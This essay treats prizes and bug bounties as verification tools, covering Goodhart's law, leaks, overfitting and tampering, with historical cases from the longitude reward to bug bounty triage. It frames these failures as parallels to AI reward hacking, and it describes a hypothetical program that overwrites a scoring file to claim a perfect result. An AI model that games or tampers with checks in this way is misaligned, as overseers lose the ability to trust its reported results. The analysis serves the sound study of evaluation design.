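# Bug bounties and prize competitions as verification tools: how solvers exploit narrow criteria, and what that implies for AI systems

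## How a prize turns a goal into a check

An inducement prize is a reward promised in advance to whoever achieves a stated result. A bug bounty applies the same idea to software, with a company promising outsiders money for each security flaw they find and report. In 1714, the British government offered a famous early prize for a method of measuring longitude. Prizes lost ground to patents and research grants in the early twentieth century but have come back strongly since the 1990s, according to Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that has run more than 100 of them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted over 2,000 prize competitions offered by US federal agencies alone by the end of fiscal year 2022.

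Every bug bounty or prize competition has to turn a goal into a testable condition. The *sponsor* offers money to bring about an *intended outcome*, and the *solver* is the person, team or AI agent trying to win it. The *criterion* is the stated condition for payment, and the *checker* is the people, data or program used to decide whether an entry meets it. A solver who meets the criterion gets paid whether or not the intended outcome happens. Developers face the same problem when they train or test an AI system against an automatic score. They call it *reward hacking* when the system scores well without doing the intended task.

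### Why pay on a check

A sponsor that already knows who can do a job, and roughly how, has little need of a prize because it can sign a contract. Drawing on a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, Challenge Works says that grants and contracts suit predictable, incremental work, while prizes make more sense when costs are uncertain and the capable people are few or widely scattered. Zients (2010), in *Guidance on the Use of Challenges and Prizes to Promote Open Government*, made much the same case to US agencies. A prize may let an agency set an important goal without choosing the team or the approach, and the agency pays only for results.

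There is some evidence that attracting more competitors helps. Challenge Works summarises a study by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani of 9,661 software contests, in which extra competitors lowered the average performance, because each had less chance of winning and so less reason to try, but raised the odds of one exceptional solution. The gain outweighed the loss for hard problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, but not for simpler ones.

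A prize helps the sponsor only if judging an entry takes less skill and time than producing one. Otherwise, the sponsor might as well have done the work itself. The sponsor also has to count the time spent checking every entry, including the hopeless ones. If 400 entries arrive and an expert needs two hours for each, checking takes 800 hours, perhaps to find a single winner.

Prizes suit mathematics well. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature, Williams gives the example of the Wolfskehl prize for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where fixing the specification in advance causes few problems. Prizes suit basic research much less well, because often no sponsor could have described its best discoveries beforehand. Williams reports wide agreement that prizes typically cannot support it.

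### Thresholds, rankings and bounties

A *threshold prize* goes to the first solver who passes a fixed mark. Challenge Works notes that this form puts speed first. A solver gains nothing from the prize by going beyond the mark, so the sponsor needs to set it at the right level. The sponsor doesn't have to pay only the first solver, though. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (2021) shows that when a sponsor cares only whether an entry clears the threshold, the best design splits the money equally among all the solvers who clear it.

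A *ranked contest* pays for the best entry at a deadline. The sponsor does not have to guess in advance how good an entry can get, and may find it easier to compare entries than to measure each one. Lazear and Rosen (1979), writing about wages, pointed out that it might cost less to observe which worker is ahead than to measure what each one produces. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) starts from the fact that a court often cannot verify what a research project achieved, which makes an ordinary contract hard to enforce. A contest with a prize announced beforehand avoids this problem because the sponsor owes the money to somebody in any case, and so gains little by pretending that the best entry was poor.

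Machine-learning contests are mostly ranked, with a program as the checker. The Netflix Prize for better film recommendations, launched in 2006, is a well-known early example. Solvers typically submit predictions for test cases whose answers the organisers keep back. During the contest, the *public leaderboard* shows each entry's score on one part of those cases. The *private leaderboard* ranks the entries on the rest and decides the winners. Hugging Face's competition platform calculates both scores at every submission but displays only the public one until the contest closes. On Kaggle, the largest host of such contests, competitors choose a few of their solutions (usually two) for the final ranking. Staff then check for rule-breaking before they make that ranking official, as *The Kaggle Book* (Packt) explains.

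A *bounty per finding*, such as a bug bounty, pays for each valid item, with no single winner and often no closing date. The sponsor does not know how many payments it will make, and it must sort real findings from mistaken ones for as long as the offer stands. Easy checking matters most here, because every report takes the sponsor some effort to read, and a false one may take almost no effort to send.

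### Four ways to pass without delivering

Solvers can meet a criterion in four different ways without producing the intended outcome. A hypothetical hospital illustrates all four. It wants a program that spots broken wrists in X-ray images, and it offers a prize to the first program that labels 95 percent of 2,000 test images correctly.

In the hospital's archive, 96 percent of the images show no fracture. An honest team trains its program to be right as often as possible, and the program ends up answering "no fracture" every time. It wins with a score of 96 percent but will never find a broken wrist. This is a *misaimed criterion*, one that a solver can meet in full and in good faith without producing what the sponsor wanted.

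Suppose the hospital notices in time and draws up a new test with as many broken wrists as sound ones. Its clerk exports the files for the broken wrists first, so a low file number now indicates a fracture. A program that picks up this pattern scores very well on the test but does badly on new patients. The file numbers are a *leak*, meaning information about the answers that solvers can use in the contest but would not have in real use.

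The clerk renames the files. A team now has a legitimate program that is right 94 percent of the time, one point short of the mark. It submits 50 slightly different versions, all tested on the same 2,000 images. On a test of that size, a 94 percent program will reach the mark by luck about three times in a hundred. If the versions make their errors independently, the chance that at least one passes is roughly four in five. The winner has an *overfitted score*, meaning that repeated tries on the same test data have raised it above what the program will get on fresh data.

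Finally, a solver submits a program that runs on the hospital's own computer, finds the file where the scoring script stores the result, and writes "100" there. This is *tampering*, which means raising the result by interfering with the checker instead of doing the task.

Of the four, only tampering necessarily involves interference. A criterion can be misaimed without bad faith, and the winning team may be as surprised as the sponsor. Leaks and overfitted scores can be deliberate or accidental, since a learning program may learn to use the file numbers without its makers knowing. Sometimes the intent is clear. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing answers from a statewide test to her pupils to improve her performance rating.

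The distinction matters mainly because the problems need different fixes. A private leaderboard guards against overfitted scores, since solvers cannot tune their entries to results they never see. It does not stop programs from exploiting the file numbers if the same pattern runs through both parts of the test data, and the useless "no fracture" program would have won on a private leaderboard as easily as on a public one.

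### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

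Many measures still work after they become targets, at least for a while, so Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan, and it is more useful to ask when measures fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. *Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, so a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall, mediocre ones. In *extremal* Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the other two. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure is only correlated with the goal, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when somebody sets out to game the measure.

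These do not match the four contest failures one to one. The team with 50 versions had a problem like the regressional kind, because it selected for luck along with skill. Tampering is adversarial. A misaimed criterion could involve any of the first three, depending on why the criterion differed from the goal.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of its errors, meaning how often the measure differs from the true goal by a very large amount. Roughly, if huge errors are vanishingly rare, the entry with the top score is probably a good one, but if the distribution has a long tail, the top score may be due more to a huge error than to merit. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and *strong*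 when it does harm.

A ranked contest selects the most extreme entry, and adding entrants makes that entry more extreme. Boudreau and his colleagues found this to be a benefit in software contests. But where the errors have a long tail, the same search will also turn up the entry that fits the criterion best for the wrong reasons, which should worry anyone who runs an open contest.

### What strong pay does to the unmeasured part

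Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how a person treats the parts of a job that nobody measures, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the measure itself. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the burden on the contractor depends only on the total attention given to the job, and that up to some point the contractor is content to work without a bonus. They also assume that without the unmeasured part, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner.

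Suppose the homeowner now adds a bonus for finishing on time. An hour spent on speed then earns the contractor more than an hour spent on care and takes the same effort, so the contractor puts all the hours into speed and the job becomes worthless. Without the bonus, the contractor does not mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk at all.

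The result depends on the assumption that hours spent on one task displace hours on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the opposite case, in which work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. The argument for rewarding the measured task is then stronger. A test of basic arithmetic, for example, might do no damage if learning arithmetic also helps children reason.

A prize sponsor cannot follow the advice to pay a flat wage, because a prize pays only for the measured part. But the sponsor can leave another reward in place for the rest. In *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, Galasso, Virag and Mitchell (2017) model an invention with several qualities, only some of which a sponsor can measure and write into a contract. They show that cash and patent rights then work as complements. The cash rewards the solver for meeting the measured target, and keeping the patent gives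 the solver a reason to make something that customers will want.

The sponsor could also measure more, but a prize with too many requirements may go unclaimed. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, rapid test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Among other requirements, the test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents per use, and give results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could interpret. Nobody claimed the prize. Williams cites the policy specialist Thomas Kalil's view that it had too many requirements, though the sum may have been too small.

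### When an exploit pays better than an honest try

A small model helps to show when a solver would be tempted to cheat. Let the prize be B. An honest attempt costs c and wins with probability p, so on average it earns pB − c. An exploit costs e and escapes the checker with probability m. If the checker catches it, the solver pays a penalty F. The exploit is the better bet when

mB − e − (1 − m)F > pB − c

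In a hypothetical competition with a $100,000 prize, an honest attempt costs $3,000 and wins one time in twenty, while an exploit costs $500 and gets past the checker one time in ten. Without a penalty, the exploit earns $9,500 on average and the honest attempt $2,000, so cheating is almost five times as profitable even though the checker stops nine exploits out of ten. With a $20,000 penalty for getting caught, the exploit loses $8,500 on average. The two approaches are equally profitable at a penalty of about $8,300. Without a penalty, the checker would have to let through no more than one exploit in forty for honest work to be at least as profitable as cheating.

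Raising the prize does not help. As long as an exploit is more likely to succeed than an honest attempt (m greater than p), a bigger prize widens the gap between their payoffs. At $200,000 and no penalty, the exploit earns $19,500 and the honest attempt $7,000. Harder problems also widen the gap, because they lower p. F is only as large as what the solver stands to lose. A ban may deter a professional with a reputation, but it matters little to someone who can easily open a new account.

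The model is crude because it assumes solvers are indifferent to risk and to right and wrong, while most people care about both. Holmstrom and Milgrom note a similar trade-off in a footnote. When an agent can manipulate the performance measure and doing so wastes resources, the best incentives balance that waste against the genuine work they encourage.

Penalties also can't correct for a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. The team with the "no fracture" program met the stated condition and broke no rule, so in the model m is 1 and F never applies. At the same illustrative prices, its entry would earn $99,500, and the hospital could change that only by rewriting the criterion before the contest began.

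## Prizes for physical results, from longitude to vaccines

### The Longitude Act and Harrison's watch

In 1714, a ship's officers could work out their latitude, or distance north or south, but had no reliable way to find their longitude, their position east or west. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*, Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree (60 geographical miles), £15,000 for accuracy within 40 miles, and £20,000 for accuracy within 30.

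According to XNATMAP's *The Longitude Reward*, half the money was due under the Act once most of the Commissioners, the judges whom Parliament had appointed, agreed that the method was accurate for a ship sailing up to 80 miles from shore. The other half depended on a voyage from Great Britain to the West Indies. The Act also required the solution to be "practicable and useful at sea", as Cambridge Digital Library notes. The accuracy requirements left little to argue about, but the Commissioners had to decide what "practicable and useful" meant.

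Sailors can find their longitude by carrying a clock set to the time at a known place. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. If a clock set to London time reads 4 p.m. at local noon, the ship is 60 degrees west of London. Half a degree is therefore two minutes, so on a 42-day voyage a clock could drift by about 2.9 seconds a day and still earn the top reward. The £10,000 reward allowed 5.7 seconds a day. John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, aimed for three seconds a day, which would have been far more accurate than the best watches of the time, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*.

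A clock that loses time steadily does no harm if the navigator knows the rate and corrects for it. But the solver has to declare the rate before the ship sails. Otherwise, he could wait for the result and pick whichever rate made the clock look best.

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large pocket watch. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761. The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts its error on arrival at five seconds, after correction for its declared rate. That is 1¼ minutes of longitude, one twenty-fourth of the error allowed for the top reward.

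The Commissioners, by then becoming known as the Board of Longitude, judged that the trials so far "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea" and ordered a second voyage, according to a minute held by Cambridge Digital Library. They also granted Harrison £2,500 because they considered the watch a useful invention, even though it had not yet met the terms of the Act. There was a case for another trial, because a watch that gains time for a month and loses the same amount over the next will still show the right time on arrival.

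The second trial went to Barbados in 1764. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had gone ahead to determine the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons, so that the watch could be checked against it. HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies* reports that his published observations put the island within 8.77 miles of its true position. H4's measured error was about 39 seconds, a little under ten miles, so the reference point was off by nearly as much as the watch seemed to be. This hardly mattered with a limit of 30 miles, but if Parliament had set the limit at ten, the trial could not have settled whether H4 met it.

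In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit of the Act, but it did not recommend paying the full reward. Under the terms summarised in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison*, Harrison would get £7,500 once he had fully explained how the watch worked and handed his timekeepers over for public use. He would get another £10,000 once other timekeepers had been made and had passed a trial to within half a degree. Parliament put the recommendations into a new Act that May.

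The Harrisons thought the Board had changed the requirements. The 1714 Act had specified an accuracy and a voyage, and H4 had met both. Harrison had worked towards that test for decades and learned only afterwards that he also had to teach his rivals. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, he walked out of one meeting swearing not to comply "so long as he had a drop of English Blood in his Body" unless the Board explained its resolutions.

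John Harrison also had reason to distrust the checker, because Maskelyne favoured a competing method, which found longitude from the Moon's position among the stars. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, William Harrison heard in Barbados that Maskelyne was competing for the reward and apparently rushed to confront him. Maskelyne then became Astronomer Royal and tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months from May 1766, and it performed badly. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, John Harrison accused him of suppressing some facts and misrepresenting others. The popular version, which The Independent traces to the writer Dava Sobel, largely favours Harrison.

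The Board's defenders can reply that Parliament wanted a method for finding longitude, and that one good watch didn't amount to a method. Harrison was in his seventies, and if nobody else could build an H4, the navy would have paid £20,000 for a single instrument that could be lost at sea. On this reading, "practicable and useful" had always included whether other people could make and use the invention. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats testing, disclosure and replicability as central to the dispute, along with accusations of self-interest.

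Later events partly supported both sides. The Board gave H4 to the watchmaker Larcum Kendall to copy in 1767, and his copy, K1, was on trial at Greenwich by March 1770, as XNATMAP's *Prior to Cook’s second voyage* records. James Cook then took K1 to the Pacific and came to rely on it, which showed that another skilled maker could reproduce the design. But marine chronometers remained very expensive, and Royal Museums Greenwich dates their wider use to the start of the 1800s, after later makers had simplified them.

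The Board was probably right to want copies, but Parliament should have asked for them in 1714. Harrison made one more watch instead of the two the Board wanted, then appealed to King George III. Parliament granted him £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, bringing his total to £23,065 over 36 years, but nobody ever officially won the top reward.

### Rat tails in Hanoi, and the cobra story

The French authorities in Hanoi had a much simpler check in 1902, and it failed much faster. Brown rats arriving by ship and train found few predators in the sewers the French had recently built. Scientists had just linked rats and their fleas to bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China. The historian Michael Vann discovered the resulting rat hunt in an archive file of about a hundred forms, each listing the rats killed in a day, and described it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.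 Vietnamese sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt rats underground, so the city offered the public a few cents per rat.

People had to bring in a rat's tail to collect the money. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials chose tails because they didn't want thousands of dead rats arriving at city hall. A tail was also easy to carry and count. The reported kill rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the total for 21 June at 20,112.

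About three months in, officials noticed live rats without tails, because people had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Officials also discovered rat farms in villages outside the city and a network smuggling in rats from across northern Vietnam. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) says that a pair breeds five times a year, with seven to 14 young in a litter. At one cent a tail, a pair could earn a farmer 35 to 70 cents a year, even before its young had bred.

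The city wanted fewer live rats in Hanoi but paid for dead ones from anywhere, which is a case of Goodhart's law. The tails were genuine, and nobody had to tamper with the count. Requiring the whole animal would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, though it would have left the city with a pile of carcasses. It would not have stopped people from farming rats or smuggling them in.

The daily totals had fallen to zero by July, when the file ends. Vann says that officials found quarantine, burning the belongings of the sick and seizing corpses more effective, though these measures angered the population. The Week claims that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with. That may be true, but the forms Vann found record only dead rats, so they cannot confirm it. His interviews also don't establish how many of the tails came from farms.

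Economists usually tell a similar story about cobras, though there is very little evidence that it happened. The British in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, residents bred them for the money, and the breeders released their stock when the government cancelled the bounty. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* uses newspapers and government records to trace the rumour that people bred snakes to collect rewards. In 1872, the Madras Presidency, a province in southern India, began paying two annas for each venomous snake. The monthly count rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and the government spent £15,728 over the year. In May 1873 it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper that September mentioned an allegation of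 breeding but doubted it, because so much wild land was full of snakes. Officials in Bombay argued in 1877 that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but they didn't cite a case.

Ten years later the government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the rumour, and the society called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". Its secretary suggested that the rumour came from people who found snake eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or of a prosecution. Friends of Snakes campaigns for snakes and dislikes the story, and the lack of records doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra. But its documents are much better evidence than an anecdote with no source, so the rats are a better historical example.

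### Two flights to the edge of space

Modern sponsors have often tried to avoid the rat-tail problem by paying for a full demonstration. In 1996 the X Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, announced a $10 million prize for a privately built craft that could take people to the edge of space. The foundation hoped the prize, later named after the Ansari family, would ultimately lead to a passenger industry.

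The craft had to reach 100 kilometres with a pilot and room for two more people, or the equivalent weight, and the same craft had to do it again within two weeks. Between flights, the team could replace no more than a tenth of the craft's mass, excluding fuel. The last two requirements did the most to make the stunt relevant to the industry, because an airline could not operate with a rocket that reached the altitude but needed rebuilding after each trip.

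SpaceShipOne, designed by Burt Rutan's company Scaled Composites, made its two qualifying flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004, carrying a pilot and ballast. The team had met every condition honestly, and the craft went to a museum without flying again. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million on the project, twice the $10 million prize.

Carrying paying passengers took much longer. Richard Branson announced Virgin Galactic that same September, planning to use the technology to fly customers from around 2007. An explosion during a test in 2007 killed three workers at Scaled Composites, and a successor craft broke up in flight in 2014, killing one of its pilots. Virgin Galactic's first commercial flight came in June 2023, nearly 19 years after the prize. Blue Origin, a rival with a different design, had carried its first paying customer in July 2021.

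The prize doesn't deserve all the blame for this. It drew 26 teams into a field that had barely existed, and nobody can say when space tourism would have started without it. Still, two flights are very little evidence of safety. A craft that had a fatal accident once in every 50 flights, a rate no airline passenger would accept, would complete two flights safely 96 percent of the time. The flights also didn't show what a ticket would cost or how many people would buy one. The prize verified that private spaceflight was possible, and the sponsor had to hope that a business would follow.

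### A route that nobody could rehearse

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted vehicles that could drive themselves. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. For the first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course of about 142 miles in the shortest time. The vehicle had to finish within ten hours and with no human control.

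A team that knew the course in advance could win such a race without solving the problem. It could drive the route beforehand, record it in detail, and build a vehicle that replayed the recording. DARPA therefore kept the route secret until about two hours before the start, when it gave the teams a list of GPS points. Teams could prepare for desert driving in general but not for that particular route, so the race tested their vehicles on unseen data, as the private test set does in a machine-learning contest.

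Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's entry went furthest, about 7.4 miles, or five percent of the way. DARPA kept its million dollars, doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005 on a new course of about 132 miles. Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 got further than the best vehicle of the year before.

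That is strong evidence of real progress, since no team could have tuned its vehicle to the second course by studying the first. But keeping the course secret prevented only that kind of shortcut. The GPS points already gave each vehicle a rough route, so it mainly had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. In the two hours before the start, people on Carnegie Mellon's team also refined the planned path using maps and images, which the rules allowed. The desert course had no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, though DARPA added moving traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge.

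The army fell far short of the target Congress had set for 2015. The competition's more visible legacy was civilian, through Google's hiring of leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for its self-driving car project. The test measured driving ability well, but it was much less effective at getting the army to its target.

### Paying for vaccines that countries ask for

In an advance market commitment, sponsors promise to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist or that poor countries can't yet get. They pay only when a buyer wants the product, so the test is customer demand rather than a demonstration. The first large commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for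 poor countries, bought the doses.

Under the terms, which took effect in 2009, a manufacturer had to sell to Gavi for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a subsidy of another $3.50 on each of its early doses, so it earned $7 on each. Its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply.

When GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010, each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15 percent of the target, so each could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, the subsidy would cover about 64 million doses, a little over two years of supply. For the rest of the ten years, each company would get at most the capped price.

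The third part was the demand test. A vaccine had to meet technical standards, including protection against strains common in poor countries, but meeting them did not trigger the main payment. Countries also had to apply for the vaccine and pay a small part of the cost themselves. Apart from a limited purchase guarantee in the first years, a company with a licensed vaccine that no health ministry wanted would earn nothing. If a sponsor pays only when people choose to use an invention, nobody has to argue, as they did in the Harrison case, about whether it is practicable and useful.

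The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had paid far too much. Pfizer and GSK had developed their vaccines for rich countries, where they could charge high prices, and would have done so without the fund. Most of the subsidy went to these two companies. The first cheaper competitor, a vaccine from the Serum Institute of India priced at about $2 a dose, did not get World Health Organization approval until the end of 2019.

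Defenders of the scheme, including the economist Michael Kremer, who had helped develop the idea, replied that the money was meant to pay for factories more than for research. A company with a vaccine for rich countries has no reason to build a plant big enough to supply poor ones too unless it expects to recover the cost. This argument has some merit. Nicaragua began using Pfizer's new vaccine in December 2010, the year it was approved in the United States, whereas poor countries had often waited a decade or more for new vaccines.

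The two arguments don't really conflict, since the subsidy may well have sped up supply and still been larger than necessary. To know how much larger, the donors would have needed to know what extra capacity cost the companies, which had no reason to tell them. The demand test could confirm that countries wanted the vaccine, but not the lowest price at which somebody would have supplied it.

### What better checks cost

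The rat-tail bounty's one real advantage was that a clerk could check an entry in a second. None of the later designs could be checked that quickly. H4's two main trials took months at sea and came more than two years apart. DARPA needed 19 months between its races, and it had to find a new route because the first race had revealed the old one. A sponsor that can run only one or two demonstrations has to judge from one or two results, and luck or unusually good conditions can account for much of each result.

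Payment on use avoids some of this, because thousands of separate decisions by customers are harder to fake than a single flight. But the money comes late, since a vaccine company has to build its plant before countries apply, and it may lose its whole investment if they prefer a competitor.

The sponsor ends up paying for that wait. Suppose a solver must invest $100 million now, has a 60 percent chance of success, and needs a 10 percent annual return. To break even, the solver would require a reward of about $183 million if the sponsor pays after one year, on a successful demonstration, or about $295 million if it pays after six years, once people are using the product. These figures assume the same chance of success in both cases, but payment on use also makes the solver bear the risk that nobody wants the product. The real difference would therefore be larger, and small teams without patient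 investors might not enter at all.

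## Cracking contests and bug bounties, 1990s to 2023

The sponsor of a cracking contest offers money to anyone who can break its cipher (a method of scrambling messages) or get into its product. Unlike the sponsors of the longitude reward and the X Prize, it usually hopes that nobody will win. If nobody claims the money, the sponsor advertises the product as secure.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

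The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called this reasoning a fallacy in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998). He objected first to the rules. People who analyse ciphers normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret, including how the cipher works. The company Jaws Technologies instead released a scrambled file, didn't explain its method, and offered a prize for the original text. The designers of FEAL, a 1980s cipher, also offered a prize for unscrambling a file. Nobody won it, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other means, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

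Schneier also complained that nobody knows how much work goes into a contest. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things. They may not even be competent. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize covers only two weeks of a cryptanalyst's time, which is not enough to dig through the code, and the cryptanalyst may earn nothing. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply, added that someone who finds a flaw might keep quiet until the product ships and then make far more money from it.

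A little probability makes the argument more precise. Suppose a flaw exists with prior probability π, and the effort that the contest attracts would find and report it with probability q. The prize goes unclaimed if there is a flaw that nobody reports, which has probability π(1 − q), or if there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − π. The total is 1 − πq, so the probability of a flaw after silence is

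π(1 − q)/(1 − πq)

If experts think a new cipher is 90 percent likely to have a flaw, and a contest with a 30 percent chance of exposing that flaw ends without a winner, the probability of a flaw falls only to 86 percent. If the contest had a 95 percent chance of exposing it, the probability falls to 31 percent. An outsider who knows only that nobody won can't tell which kind of contest it was, so an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless the amount of effort is known. A successful break proves that there is a flaw, however little effort went into finding it.

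Schneier's objections are all reasons to think q is low or unknown. If ten analysts each have a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw and work independently, q is about 0.65, and silence leaves a 76 percent chance of a flaw. If they all try the same thing, q stays at 0.1 and the chance of a flaw is 89 percent. The mailing-list objection also lowers q. If a contest is 95 percent likely to find the flaw but only half of the successful breakers would report it, q falls to 0.475 and the chance of a flaw after silence goes back up to 83 percent.

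Schneier thought some contests were good. He considered the security company RSA's challenges to factor large numbers and search for cipher keys fair because researchers already wanted to work on those problems. McLellan (1997) posted the terms of a cipher contest in which the prize depended on speed. A solver who needed between a quarter and half of the previous winner's time would get $5,000, one who needed between half and three quarters would get $1,000, and a slower one would get nothing. Such a contest measures how long an attack takes, which is useful to know even when everyone expects the attack to succeed. Schneier offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish, without defining in advance what counted as a successful attack.

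Even a well-specified problem can go unsolved for years before someone solves it. In 1977 the writer Martin Gardner claimed that 129-digit numbers would never be factored, as Schneier recalled in *Essays* (1998), but someone factored one in 1994. It took 17 years partly because computers had been slow, so the chance of success was rising throughout that time.

### Telegram's contests

The messaging app Telegram faced the problem of unfair rules in December 2013, when it offered $200,000 in Bitcoin to anyone who could crack its encryption. *Telegram issues $200,000 in Bitcoins challenge to crack code* (Owano, 2013) describes the terms. Every day, a user called Paul would send a user called Nick a message containing a secret email address. To win, a solver had to decipher the message and write to that address.

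Critics objected that solvers could only look at encrypted traffic. An attacker who controlled the network or Telegram's servers could also change messages, replay old ones or pose as one of the users. Moxie Marlinspike, who developed a rival messaging system, made the point by publishing a deliberately weak scheme and challenging Telegram to break it under the same rules. In the same month, a programmer who had read Telegram's published protocol found that the way two phones agreed on a key could have let whoever ran the servers eavesdrop. Telegram rewarded him, but its contest could not have exposed this weakness because the solvers did not control the servers.

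Telegram responded with a second contest, which offered $300,000 and gave solvers full control of the communication lines and the servers. They could intercept and alter messages, choose some of the text and replay old traffic. This answered the main complaint well. Nobody won this contest either, and that is better evidence of security than the lack of a winner in the first.

The second contest still assumed careful users. Under the detailed rules, Paul and Nick carried out every recommended security check, compared pictures of their keys over a separate channel at the start of each chat, and stopped accepting messages if any check failed. Many real users would skip these steps. The contest also covered only Secret Chats, a feature that users have to choose, so the lack of a winner was at best evidence about the security of that feature when people use it carefully. Cryptography Engineering's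 *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) disputes that Telegram should be called an encrypted messenger at all.

### From one prize to a standing offer

The sponsor of a bug bounty assumes that its product has flaws, so it doesn't need a lack of reports to prove that the product is secure. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) credits Netscape, which made an early web browser, with starting the practice in 1995. Mozilla has paid for reports of flaws in its Firefox browser since 2004. From 2017 to 2019 it paid $965,750 for 348 bugs, or about $2,775 each, according to Mozilla's *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020).

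Google began offering cash for bug reports around 2010. Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers* reported that about 30 software vendors and projects had bounties by 2013, but Adobe, Apple and Oracle had none. The Pentagon announced its own programme in March 2016, and AI companies later offered bounties for faults in their models.

Many smaller sponsors use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which connects them with solvers, usually called hunters, and handles reports and payments. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts HackerOne's totals at over 1,400 participating organisations, 450,000 registered hackers and more than $62 million in bounties.

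### How a report becomes a payment

The sponsor first publishes a *scope*, which lists the products hunters may test, the methods they may use and the kinds of flaw that earn money. The scope also permits testing that might otherwise be illegal.

Suppose a hunter is testing the website of GoTranscript, a transcription company, and discovers that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's file. The hunter writes a report describing the flaw and how to repeat it. Someone acting for the sponsor then follows those steps, and if the file opens, the flaw is real. This check is the start of *triage*, which means deciding which reports are real and how serious they are.

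Under GoTranscript's *Security policy*, rewards depend on severity: $50 for a flaw with no real security impact, $200 for one with limited impact or one that needs a user's help, $500 for access to other users' data, and $2,000 for full control of accounts or of the system. The hunter's discovery fits the $500 definition almost exactly. In Google's more complicated system, reviewers assess the importance of the product under attack separately from the severity of the attack, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. The published table gives only maximum rewards, and reviewers adjust the payment according to how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is.

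Before paying, the sponsor also checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw. Generally, only the first report of a reproducible and fixable flaw earns a reward, according to *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017). Later reports count as duplicates, even if the hunters worked independently.

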